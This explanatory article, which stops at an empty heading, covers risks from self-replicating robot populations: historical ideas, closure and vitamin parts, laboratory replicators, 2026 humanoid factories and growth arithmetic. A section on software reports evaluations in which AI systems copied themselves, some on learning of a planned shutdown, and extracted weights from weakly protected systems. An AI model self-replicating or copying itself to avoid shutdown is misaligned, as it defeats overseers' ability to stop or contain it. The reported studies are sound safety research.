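# Risks from self-replicating, networked robot populations with open-ended goals

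## What is the scenario, and where did the idea come from?

A self-replicating robot population is a group of machines that builds more machines of its own kind. Since the nineteenth century, writers and engineers have asked what would happen to people if such a population grew without human help and for purposes unrelated to humans. In the scenario involving robots of ordinary size, the machines run on networked software, and people lose access to energy, materials, land and income because the robots are using these resources. This could happen without the robots attacking anyone.

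As an argument it has four premises:

1. Robots can produce more robots without people, from the raw materials onwards.
2. They share what they learn quickly, so that a skill one machine acquires soon belongs to all of them.
3. Their goals give human welfare no weight.
4. Their use of resources becomes too large, or grows too fast, for people to reverse.

The scenario depends on some of these premises more than others. If robots still need people to make some part, those people can stop the growth by withholding it. If the robots' goals give enough weight to human welfare, a large robot population is just a very productive industry. Fast shared learning seems less essential, because robots that learn slowly could also crowd people out, though later and with more warning. The premise about resources combines a claim about size with a claim about speed, and either would be enough. A modest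 population that doubles faster than governments can agree on a response may be as hard to reverse as a huge one that grows slowly.

The scenario does not require robots to hate people or be conscious. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin (2020), two researchers who build lifelike systems in software, write that even very simple physical replicators might threaten humanity before they had evolved any complex or intelligent behaviour. If they multiplied and diversified much faster than living things, they could form their own ecosystem and deprive the existing one of matter, energy and space. Taylor and Dorin compare such replicators to invasive species. They present this as a possibility, without giving a probability, and they think that large physical replicators able to evolve are the least likely kind to appear soon.

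### The basic terms

A replicator is a machine, or a group of machines, that produces working copies of itself from parts or raw materials. A mine, a smelter, a chip plant and an assembly line count as one replicator if together they can produce another such set, so no single robot has to contain a factory.

The term "self-replicating" slightly overstates the machine's own role. Taylor and Dorin insist that copying is always a joint product of a structure and its surroundings. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, illustrated this in 1962 with the yawn, which reproduces very well in a room full of people. So for any supposed replicator, one has to ask how much of the copying depends on its surroundings.

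Closure is the degree to which a replicating system supplies its own parts, materials, energy and information instead of importing them. A system has production closure if it can make all its components, and material closure if it can gather all the raw materials it needs from its surroundings. Even a robot factory that makes everything except its chips cannot finish more robots once its supply of chips runs out.

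Fitness is the expected rate at which a machine produces offspring that can themselves reproduce. A machine that makes a thousand sterile copies has a fitness of zero, however good the copies are at their jobs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) presents a model in which long-run success depends on how well a system's descendants design successful descendants of their own, not on immediate fitness alone.

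A side effect is a consequence that a machine's goal neither rewards nor penalizes. When a mining robot drains a village well, the loss of the well is a side effect if the robot's goal doesn't include it. If the goal includes even a small penalty for the loss, the robot has to weigh it, and the question becomes whether the penalty is large enough.

### Two kinds of replicator, two kinds of open-ended goal

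Engineers mostly want replicators as factories. One machine, sent to a desert or the Moon, would build copies of itself and then useful goods, so output would multiply after a single initial cost. Taylor and Dorin call these manufacturing replicators "maker-replicators". Designers of these machines want faithful copies and treat evolution as a fault to prevent. An evolving replicator, which Taylor and Dorin call an "evo-replicator", makes copies that inherit variations. Some of these variations affect how well the copies reproduce, so natural selection acts on them. Artificial life researchers build such systems on purpose to see what selection will produce.

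In 2020, hardware projects focused largely on manufacturing replicators and had mostly produced only concepts and prototypes, while working evolving replicators existed as software. Researchers disagree about whether the two kinds would remain distinct in real-world use. A 1980 NASA study on self-replicating factories for space suggested that any machine able to reproduce in unstructured surroundings must probably also be able to reprogram itself to some extent. Robert Freitas, who took part in that study, and Ralph Merkle later argued that engineers could design replicators that cannot evolve, for instance by keeping people in control of the instructions or the raw materials.

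"Open-ended goal" also has two meanings. It can mean an unbounded goal, one that is never complete because more resources always allow more of it, such as "make as much steel as possible" rather than "make a thousand tonnes". It can also mean a goal that can change without a fixed limit. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov considered this possibility in 1961, when he asked whether machines could set themselves problems that their makers had never given them. He saw no objection in principle for anyone who thinks that living things are material systems.

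The changeable sense of "open-ended" is close to what artificial-life researchers call open-ended evolution, the capacity to keep producing new adaptations indefinitely. Taylor and Dorin reported in 2020 that no artificial system had this capacity, since all of them settled down after an initial burst of novelty. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, still listed it among the field's greatest challenges and conjectured that programs may fail at it because a formal system cannot change its own axioms. A robot population's goals could still drift somewhere harmful without endless novelty.

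The two senses support different arguments. A manufacturing replicator that copies itself perfectly and has an unbounded goal is dangerous because it never changes and can always use another hectare of land or another power station. If an evolving replicator starts with a modest, kindly goal, some copies will inherit changes that make them spend less effort on that goal and more on reproduction, and those copies will become common. Van Hateren makes the related point in *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) that agents whose overall goal is fast reproduction would compete with people and probably would not share human goals.

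The remedies also differ. A firm upper limit on the goal would address the problem of unbounded goals, but it gives little protection if copies can lose the limit through mutation. Perfect copying prevents such mutations, but it also preserves a badly chosen goal forever.

The two arguments are also hard to combine. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) compares them in an appendix. In the goal-based argument, an AI pursues its objective to the extreme, and AIs with very different objectives seek the same means, such as power. In the evolutionary argument, selfish behaviour can appear with or without intent, and pursuing an objective to the extreme can lower fitness. If that is right, selection might eliminate the single-minded steelmaker before it covered the continent. Anyone who relies on both arguments has to explain why it would survive.

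### From Butler to Drexler

The idea of a machine that copies itself is older than the fear of such machines. In 1802 William Paley, an English clergyman, imagined a watch that made exact copies of itself, and argued that even this watch must have had a designer. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and within four years someone had applied his theory of evolution to machines.

Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, that people were creating their own successors. He reasoned that machines would at first need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring, and so would keep people in comfort, much as people keep horses and dogs. He then imagined a time when machines had developed reproductive organs of their own. This is the premise of production without people, and Butler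 saw that it would remove the machines' reason to treat people well.

Butler also considered that it might become impossible to get rid of machines. He advised destroying them all at once, and said that if people found this impossible, it would show that they had already "raised a race of beings whom it is beyond our power to destroy". In his account, the obstacle is people's economic reliance on machines, whereas later writers stressed speed. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) added that machines could reproduce collectively, as a society, and that people would help them because it was profitable. It is hard to say how seriously he meant any of this, and commentators still disagree about whether he was supporting or criticising Darwin.

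In a chapter of her last book, published in 1879, George Eliot retold the story with machines that lack consciousness. They supply, repair and reproduce themselves, put first the unskilled and then the most gifted people out of work, and finally replace humanity.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", robots do nearly all the work in the factory that makes them, and people hold only the senior posts. The formula for the robots' living material is kept in a safe. When the robots revolt, the last people alive hope to bargain with the formula but find that it is already lost.

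In the terms above, Čapek's robots lack closure only in information, and the plot depends on who holds the missing information. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) found that Čapek was the only early writer they reviewed who engaged seriously with human control over robots' reproduction. His catastrophe does require hatred, though, and the robots rebel after a scientist experiments with giving them feelings such as pain and irritability.

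The mathematician John von Neumann moved the subject from fiction to theory. By 1948 he had outlined a machine that builds whatever a coded description specifies and also copies the description. Given a description of itself, the machine reproduces. Because he set aside fuel and energy, he showed that production without people involves no logical paradox, but not how to engineer it.

Anatoly Dneprov's 1958 Russian story *Crabs on the Island* comes closer than Čapek's work to depicting harm as a side effect. An inventor releases a self-copying metal crab on an island he has stocked with metal, hoping that competition will breed better weapons. The crabs multiply and evolve, and eventually a large one kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

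In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, calculated how fast self-replicating machines could multiply. He imagined a microscopic replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would produce more than 68 billion replicators, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, except that their bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before. Drexler was illustrating both the power and the limits of exponential growth. He also observed that replicators might be "superior" in competition and still be worth less than a species of crabgrass, which is the scenario's premise about goals without any suggestion of malice.

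Shared learning has the least precedent of the four premises. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall described a learning machine that makes others like itself and so builds up inherited instinct, and the NASA study discussed a parent machine that copies its learned "brain state" into its offspring. In both cases knowledge passes from parent to offspring. The robot scenario also requires machines already at work to share what they learn with each other. Butler's letter, Čapek's play, von Neumann's theory and Drexler's warning do not depend on such sharing.

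### Grey goo and self-copying programs

People often confuse the robot scenario with "grey goo", Drexler's name for runaway microscopic machines that kill by consuming living matter as they multiply. Grey goo needs no intelligence, no network and no goal beyond copying itself. Robots of ordinary size would need ores, refined metals, electricity and sites, most of which already have owners, so they would do harm by displacing people, which could take much longer.

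Objections to the grey goo scenario therefore do not automatically apply to the scenario involving larger robots, or vice versa. Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", and he has argued that useful nanotechnology does not need free-roaming replicators. His argument offers some reassurance about grey goo but has little bearing on larger robots. However, Taylor and Dorin expect results at the molecular scale before anything large, and consider runaway copying harder to guard against at that scale.

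Programs that copy themselves between computers are a related but separate case. The Morris worm of 1988 spread across the internet and caused widespread damage, but it ran on machines that people had built and were powering. Such a program has almost no closure and needs none. It can multiply far faster than any factory, but it adds no hardware. Taylor and Dorin rate malicious or runaway software as the most pressing near-term risk from replicators of any kind. They point to Stuxnet, a worm that apparently damaged Iran's nuclear-enrichment facilities, as a sign that the harm can extend beyond computers. A program could also spread through an existing fleet of robots and control thousands of them without building any. It would become part of this scenario only if those robots then made more robots.

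## Can robots build robots without people?

Robots do not yet build robots without people, in factories or in laboratories. Von Neumann's theory showed that machines can copy themselves in principle. The practical question is whether they can supply everything a copy needs, including the factory that makes it. In experiments, small robots have assembled copies of themselves from modules that people built. In 2026, three companies started plants or production lines for humanoid robots where machines do part of the work, but all three still depend on human staff and on parts from elsewhere.

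### Von Neumann's design

It is natural to think that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, because it has to hold the plan of the product as well as the tools for building it. If so, each generation of machines would be simpler than the one before, and a line of self-copying machines would soon die out. Von Neumann found a way around this. He presented it in a 1948 lecture and developed it in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which his colleague Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966, after von Neumann's death. His machine has four parts:

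1. A constructor (A) reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from parts lying around it.
2. A copier (B) duplicates any description without acting on it.
3. A controller (C) switches the other two on in the right order.
4. A description, which can be something like a punched tape, specifies A, B and C. Write it as φ(A + B + C).

The process starts with one machine, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), where A is the constructor, B the copier, C the controller and φ(A + B + C) the description of all three. The controller has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller. This new machine has no description yet, so it could not reproduce. The controller then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and separates the new machine from the original. The two machines now have the same form, and either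 can repeat the process.

The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as an object to copy. If the constructor had to build the new description by following instructions, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. Copying avoids this infinite regress because the copier doesn't need to interpret the description. Living cells do much the same when they read DNA to make proteins and copy it before they divide. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

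The description can also include any other machine D, and each copy then builds D as well. If D is a steel mill, the result is a manufacturing replicator. If copying errors alter the part of the tape that specifies D, the offspring inherit the change and can still reproduce, which is the starting point for an evolving replicator.

Von Neumann put his machine in a store with an unlimited supply of ready-made parts. Outside the theory, someone has to fill the store.

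### What a copy needs

For a robot population, closure has at least five components:

- **Parts.** The system has to make every component: motors, gears, bearings, battery cells, sensors and chips. It also has to make the machines that make them. A plant that turns out robots but no lathes, furnaces or test rigs is making a product, and has not copied itself.
- **Materials.** It has to find ores and refine them to the purity each part requires, including copper for motor windings, rare earths for magnets, lithium for batteries and very pure silicon for chips.
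- **Energy.** It needs enough power to run itself and to build the copy, and it must be able to build more generators and power lines as it grows.
- **Information.** Blueprints and control software are the obvious part. The know-how for dealing with a contaminated batch or a drifting machine tool is harder to write down, and in existing factories much of it is in the heads of technicians.
- **Repair.** Robots and factories wear out. If the machines cannot replace a worn bearing in a furnace, the population will eventually need someone who can.

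Engineers often quote closure, the share of each new robot that the population can make itself, as a percentage of mass. This can mislead, because a part that weighs little can still limit growth. If a population makes 95% of each robot's mass but cannot make chips, and each robot needs *c* chips, a stock of *S* chips is enough to finish at most *S/c* more robots. With 3,000 chips and three per robot, the population can finish 1,000 more, whether it starts with ten robots or ten thousand. Once the stock runs out, it can finish at most *F/c* robots a year, where *F* is the number of chips delivered each year. Raising closure from 95% to 99% doesn't change these limits if chips are in the remaining 1%.

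A robot population could become less limited by its dependence on outside chip supplies. Chips are light, so the population or its owner could buy a large stock before anyone objected. Robots could also salvage chips from other machines or use simpler chips that are easier to make, although a robot that runs a large AI model on board needs a lot of computing power. These options would delay the effect of a supply cut-off. Removing the limit would require a chip industry inside the system, with its own optics, chemicals and ultra-clean plants.

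NASA's 1980 study is still one of the few attempts to estimate closure for a whole industrial system. Its participants sketched a lunar factory that would start from a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, mine the lunar soil, and copy itself in about a year. They assessed closure by asking whether the factory could make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers, and fast enough. They judged that it could reach roughly 90 to 96% closure. They called the remaining 4 to 10% "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These would have to be sent from Earth, at least at first.

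The design appealed to a space agency because 4 to 10 tonnes of cargo would yield a 100-tonne factory. In the robot scenario, needing that cargo is a weakness, because whoever sends it can stop. The figures are also only estimates from a summer's design work. Nobody has built the factory, and nobody knows whether the last 4% would be the only difficult part.

### Replicators in the laboratory

Physical experiments have concentrated on assembly, a much smaller problem. Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues reported the best-known one in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). Their robot was a stack of four cubes, each about 10 centimetres across and cut along a diagonal so that one half could swivel against the other. Electromagnets on the faces let cubes grip and release each other. The stack bent over, picked up new cubes from fixed feeding points and built a second stack like itself in about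 two and a half minutes.

The copy was real in that it could do what its parent had done. But people had made the cubes, each with a motor, a processor and a program already inside. People also put new cubes at the feeding points, and the table supplied the power. The robot only arranged the cubes, much as von Neumann's machine arranged the parts in its well-stocked store.

Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida (2015) automated a different part of the process in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*. Their "mother robot" was a commercial robot arm that glued plastic cubes, some with motors in them, into small walkers. A camera measured how far each walker moved, and a program kept the better designs and varied them for the next generation. The best walkers of the last generation moved about twice as fast as the best of the first. People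 still supplied the arm, the cubes and the glue, and the walkers could not reproduce because they could not build anything.

Lipson also worked on the most recent of these projects, *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), which sets a stricter rule. Growth counts as "robot metabolism" only if the robot relies on its own abilities or on help from robots made of the same components, and takes only energy and robot parts from outside. This rule would exclude Brodbeck's arm, which was not made of the cubes it glued.

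The robots are built from bars that are 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43 centimetres and have a magnet at each end. One bar can only crawl back and forth. Three can form a triangle that steers around obstacles, and six can fold into a tetrahedron that topples along the ground. In one trial, a tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which raised its speed on a slope by about two-thirds. In another, the robot dropped a bar whose battery had run down and picked up a replacement. This is a limited form of repair, since it only works if a spare is nearby.

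The experiment closest to reproduction used a tetrahedron robot that already had a seventh bar as a walking stick. From a platform, it reached down through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of six bars until they could close into a new tetrahedron. The team needed 61 trials to find a set-up and procedure that worked. After the last change, three of ten attempts produced a tetrahedron. A tetrahedron can pick up a seventh bar and become the same kind of robot as its helper, so the team has shown the steps of a replication cycle, but in separate experiments.

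People did more in these trials than the videos might suggest. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a pre-written movement. The researchers also built the slopes, ledges and obstacles that made the folding possible, and adjusted them between attempts. Each bar was built around off-the-shelf components, and its materials cost more than $200.

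To see what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars moved at random. The flat six-bar shape appeared in 44.3% of runs, helped by starting positions that favoured it. The tetrahedron did not appear. The team concluded that it would have appeared with more runs and more time, and that the bars could therefore "grow" even by moving randomly. That may be true, but tetrahedra could still form far too rarely to sustain a population.

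### The robot factories of 2026

Commercial factories already make complicated robots in large numbers, and their owners are trying to reduce the human labour involved. Three of these factories have been described as "robots building robots", or in similar terms.

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at a new plant in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year and a rate of one robot every ten minutes. These figures describe the plant's intended output, and they are consistent if the line runs for about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one eight-hour shift on 200 days. According to Geekweek's *Jeden robot co 10 minut. Chiny uruchomiły fabrykę, która produkuje je masowo*, UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took about six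 months to build its first thousand Walker S2 robots, an industrial model. In March the chief executive had spoken of producing 10,000 units in 2026, as CnTechPost's *UBTech partners with Siemens to accelerate mass production of humanoid robots* (2026) reported. If he meant full-size robots, first-half sales were less than a tenth of that number.

The humanoids in the Liuzhou plant, two UBTECH models, stack and unstack pallets, load the production lines and carry materials alongside human operators. Final assembly relies on other equipment. Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți*, citing the company's statement, lists collaborative robot arms, driverless carts, rotating workbenches and power-assisted manipulators. Such manipulators usually take the weight of a part while a person guides it, so people probably still do a good deal of the fitting. A production system that UBTECH developed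 with Siemens schedules the work and tracks the parts.

The company's account of the plant covers assembly, testing and storage, and does not indicate that motors, battery cells or chips are made there. tech360.tv links the improving quality of Chinese motor systems, ball screws and gears to the country's electric-vehicle suppliers. Antena 3 reports that UBTECH's vice-president, Pang Jianxin, has called mass production inseparable from China's supply chain. The plant therefore has low closure, even though it has the best claim of the three to using humanoids to make humanoids.

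On 8 September 2026 XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, started a production line in Guangzhou for its humanoid robot, IRON. The first unit went through automated final assembly and walked off the line. XPeng said it had automated more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). By November the chairman, He Xiaopeng, was describing a "fully automated assembly line", in the words of Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate if the second refers only to final assembly. The 80% figure is a share of the processes XPeng counts as core, so it does not measure how many hours people work or how many parts come from elsewhere.

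XPeng has not yet shown that it can build its IRON humanoid in volume. techAU's *XPENG's IRON humanoid walks off a new production line* points out that being able to build one robot on a line doesn't prove that the company can build a thousand. XPeng first planned mass production by the end of 2026, then moved the date to January 2027. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the line is designed to build one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity.

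XPeng has not announced a role for IRON on this line. The robot is to work first as a customer guide in the company's shops, and He told the November audience that its hands were still at an early stage of development. The automation therefore seems to consist of ordinary factory machinery, which carmakers have used for decades. People are still heavily involved in the wider project. Gasgoo reports that nearly 10,000 hardware, software and production staff from the car division are supporting it.

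IRON uses three Turing chips, which Business Today's *Forget car factories* describes as "in-house", and the production version is to have solid-state batteries. Companies that design their own chips usually pay a specialised foundry to make them, and a carmaker's robot line has none of the equipment for it, so "in-house" does not mean that the line can make all of a robot's parts.

**1X in Hayward.** On 30 April 2026, 1X, a company founded in Norway, announced full-scale production of its home robot Neo in Hayward, California. It gives more detail about parts than the other two companies. 1X (2026) says it designs and makes its own motors, batteries, structures, transmissions and sensors, and automated lines wind the copper coils for the motors. Each Neo also has a Jetson Thor, a computer from the American chip company Nvidia. 1X doesn't specify whether it makes the battery cells or only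 the packs around them. This matters a great deal for closure, because making cells requires its own chemical industry.

More than 200 people worked at the plant that makes Neo home robots when it opened. The company's video of the factory showed many of them on the line, and Neos were not yet building Neos, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026). The founder, Bernt Børnich, called having Neos build Neos a long-term goal and said that expansion would need "a lot of hands that know how to help build", meaning human workers.

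These plants suggest that "robots building robots" conflates two kinds of progress, the share of labour that robots perform and the share of parts that the system makes. UBTECH has gone furthest in using its own robots for labour. 1X appears to be ahead in making parts, though it has no humanoids on the line. A robot population that could grow without people would need both kinds of progress, as well as mines, refineries and chip plants that run without staff.

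A robot population that reproduces without people would also need to reproduce the factory. The Liuzhou plant makes humanoids but not rotating workbenches, driverless carts or inspection tunnels, so even if humanoids did every job there, they would produce more workers but not a second plant. More capable humanoids could change this, since a machine that can do any manual job could in principle build a factory, wire it and work in the mine that supplies it. The case for fast progress towards closure rests on that possibility. In the evidence from 2026, however, robots stack pallets beside people, and others are intended to greet customers.

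Butler's point in *Erewhon* was that people would help machines reproduce because it paid, and this applies to every plant described here. Dependence on people limits a robot population only if those people would be willing to stop supplying it.

### Software that copies itself

Copying software requires far less than building a robot. A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs it. If a suitable computer is already available, copying the model means transferring these files and starting the program. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can do this by themselves.

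*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that AI systems built on two freely downloadable models, from Meta and Alibaba, could replicate themselves. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, then expanded the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They gave each model a program that let it run commands on a computer and asked it to replicate, without telling it how. An attempt succeeded if it produced a separate, running copy that had the same abilities and would keep working if the original stopped. Each model had ten attempts.

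Eleven of the 32 AI systems copied themselves at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% of attempts at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The team also reported some cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being explicitly told to.

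Copying itself in this experiment was easier for the system than escaping into the outside world would be. The target was a virtual machine in the team's own test environment, which the system could access and which had basic tools installed. Nobody was trying to stop the copying, and the copy did not have to pay for its computer. The 2024 paper nonetheless warned that such systems would "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". The experiment gives evidence about whether a system can copy files and start programs, but very little about whether AI systems would behave in this way.

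RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, breaks AI self-replication in the outside world into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power and model weights and keeping copies running. The best models at the time could rent computers from a cloud provider and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

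*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a later test of 21 model variants. Each was told to keep a service running in a test cluster while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. The instruction did not mention copying. To succeed, a model had to recognize that adding instances to the old service would not work and start a separate one. Most variants launched extra instances at some point, but 14 of the 21 never completed the task. The best, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed it in 70% of its attempts. In some of the failures, which are relevant to the risk of uncontrolled replication, models kept launching instances after they had enough or after doing so had stopped helping.

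This was a weaker form of copying than in the Fudan experiments. In the successful run that Liu and colleagues show, the agent started a new instance from a software image already stored for it. Commercial models such as Claude usually run on servers that their developer controls, so starting another instance of the program that calls the model does not copy the model itself. Pan and colleagues mainly tested downloadable models because, with a hosted model, the original and the replica both stop if the company switches off its server. As with the missing chip, someone else holds a part that the copy needs, in this case the model's weights.

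The models in these tests date from 2024 to mid-2025. Systems released since then are much better at long computing tasks, so they could probably succeed more often. Better software could also supply some of the information that a robot factory now gets from its engineers and technicians. That would reduce one of the five dependencies, but it would not reduce the need for chips, ore and power.

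## How fast could a robot population grow?

Robots that could make everything they need, including factories, would multiply exponentially. Published estimates of the doubling time for machines of ordinary size mostly fall between three months and two years. These estimates assume machines can already do the work people now do in mines, in factories and on building sites. If the robots need even one part that only people can make, their growth soon slows from exponential to linear, and may stop altogether.

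### The growth equation

Take one robot together with its share of the factories, mines and power stations that robots need, and call this a set. If each set builds one more set in a time T, a population of N₀ robots becomes 2N₀ after T, 4N₀ after 2T and 8N₀ after 3T. After any time t it has doubled t/T times, so

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

The doubling time T depends on how much labour, machinery and energy a new set requires, and on how much of each the existing sets can spare. If a new set takes L hours of robot work and each robot can spend H hours a year on expansion, the labour requirement alone makes T at least L/H years.

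Suppose that making a robot and its parts takes 500 hours of robot work, and that building its share of new factories, mines and power stations takes another 5,500. A robot that works 8,000 hours a year and spends a quarter of them on repairs and other duties has 6,000 hours left, so the population doubles in a year. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Leaving out the 5,500 hours would make the population seem to double in a month. The output of a robot plant, such as the one robot every ten minutes planned for Liuzhou, is therefore not enough to calculate a doubling time.

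Energy and machinery impose limits of the same form. If a set takes E units of energy to build and each existing set can spare P units a year, T is at least E/P years. The slowest input sets the limit, because extra robot labor doesn't help when power is short. Construction time adds a further delay, since a half-built smelter produces no metal.

Growing from 10,000 robots to one billion means multiplying by 100,000, which takes 16.6 doublings. The doubling times in this table are also assumptions:

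| Doubling time | Time to reach 10 million | Time to reach 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | about 4 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | about 17 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | about 83 years |

Starting with 100,000 robots instead of 10,000 makes little difference by comparison, because it saves only 3.3 doublings. Most of the growth comes late. With a doubling time of one year, a population of 10,000 would grow to only ten million in the first ten years, then add the other 990 million in less than seven.

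### One imported part

Now suppose that each robot needs three chips that only people can make, and that people deliver six million chips a year. The population can then grow by at most two million robots a year, however many are already at work. If it starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, it reaches this limit in seven or eight years. After that, it grows by two million a year and takes about 500 more years to reach a billion.

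That calculation assumes that robots never wear out. If they last ten years and nobody reuses their chips, the population levels off at 20 million instead of reaching a billion, because at that size two million robots wear out each year, as many as are built.

The chip makers might expand production. If they doubled deliveries every five years, the population would reach a billion about 31 years after it first hit the limit, again ignoring wear. By then it would be doubling about every five years, however fast the robots could build everything else, because in the long run a population can't grow faster than the supply of its slowest-growing essential input.

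### Desert machines

In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt of Los Alamos National Laboratory published one of the fastest growth estimates for machines of ordinary size. They had been looking for a way to turn carbon dioxide into carbonate rock. Lackner recalled in Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* that the job would need too much machinery for anyone to afford unless the machines built copies of themselves.

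*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a proposed colony of robots called auxons. Most of the robots are 10 to 30 centimetres in size and run on electrified ceramic tracks. Some scrape up desert soil, and others carry it to ovens, which reach up to 2,300°C and separate out the ten most common elements. Other robots shape the metals and silicon into machine parts and solar panels, and assemble them. Using only sunlight, soil and air, the colony would double every three to six months.

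Using common elements helps to explain the speed, because robots that need only the main ingredients of soil don't have to dig up and heat tonnes of it for a few grams of something rare. But Lackner and Wendt did not work out which elements the auxons, their furnaces and their chip plant would contain, so they did not show that common ones would be enough. Freitas and Merkle also note that hydrogen in the ovens would leak easily at 1,800°C and could explode in air, and that other designers have preferred cooler processes.

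Geometry would also limit the growth of such a colony. If replicators build their copies next to themselves, those in the middle soon run out of room and only those at the edge can continue. Freitas and Merkle conclude that exponential growth on the surface of a planet lasts only a few generations, after which the population grows roughly with the square of time. For example, a square colony 1,000 kilometres across would have to extend every edge outward by about 200 kilometres to double its area. Doing so in three to six months means building outward by one to two kilometres a day along the entire boundary. Robots that could ship parts to distant sites would have more room to expand, but they would need roads, ports and vehicles.

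Larger replicators also tend to take longer to copy themselves. On a chart of natural and proposed replicators, Freitas and Merkle find that replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a machine 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. An auxon of about 20 kilograms would take four and a half months, and NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory would take a year. Freitas's design for a self-copying space probe, at 443 tonnes, would take 54 years. The probe is only about four times as heavy as the factory, so factors other than mass evidently matter a lot. All three are paper designs, so agreement between them is weak evidence about machines that someone might build.

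### An economy that builds its own workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, based his analysis in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) on existing industry. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. He assumed that AI could do any work a person can, replaced human labour with robots and computers, and treated those as goods the economy also has to produce.

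He then used another of von Neumann's methods, which finds the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its output. He calculated that physical output could double about once a year. With construction time included, doubling would take longer, but still well under two years. Without fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants require more capital. If the economy reinvested only half of its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

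Existing economies grow far more slowly, which Binder attributes mainly to a limited supply of labour. A country gains little from building more factories than its workers can staff, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Once factories can make robot workers, reinvesting much more becomes worthwhile. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

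A yearly doubling is the maximum for an economy already organised for growth. Growth from today's economy would be slower, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production climbs from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Opinions on the premise vary widely. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind Binder's essay, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best, while people closer to AI development tend to imagine something far more radical. The series cites a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought as one example of the second view. Binder thinks current AI systems are not close to doing all human work.

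An obvious objection is that mining could limit growth. Binder replies that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth, and that there are enough minerals for a much larger economy. He expects only cheap oil to run short. This is a good answer to the worry that ore will become expensive, though his main estimate leaves out depletion. It is less convincing about delay, because a new mine can take years to open, and until it does, factories cannot get copper from it at any price.

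Supply chains could also slow growth, because a missing part can stop production however little the economy spends on it. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference to the growth rate. But the tables behind this estimate are in dollars and average over everything an industry makes, so a machine that only a handful of companies know how to build is counted like any other purchase. If chip plants took five years to double their output, the supply of chips would eventually limit how fast the robot population could grow.

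Binder also considers work that machines might never learn. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from other tasks could move to the remaining ones, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. The robots would still depend on people throughout that growth.

Binder has estimated how quickly industry could copy itself if machines could do all the work and their owners reinvested most of the proceeds. Someone who reposted a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) on a discussion forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because both conditions need separate evidence.

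### Robot numbers in 2026

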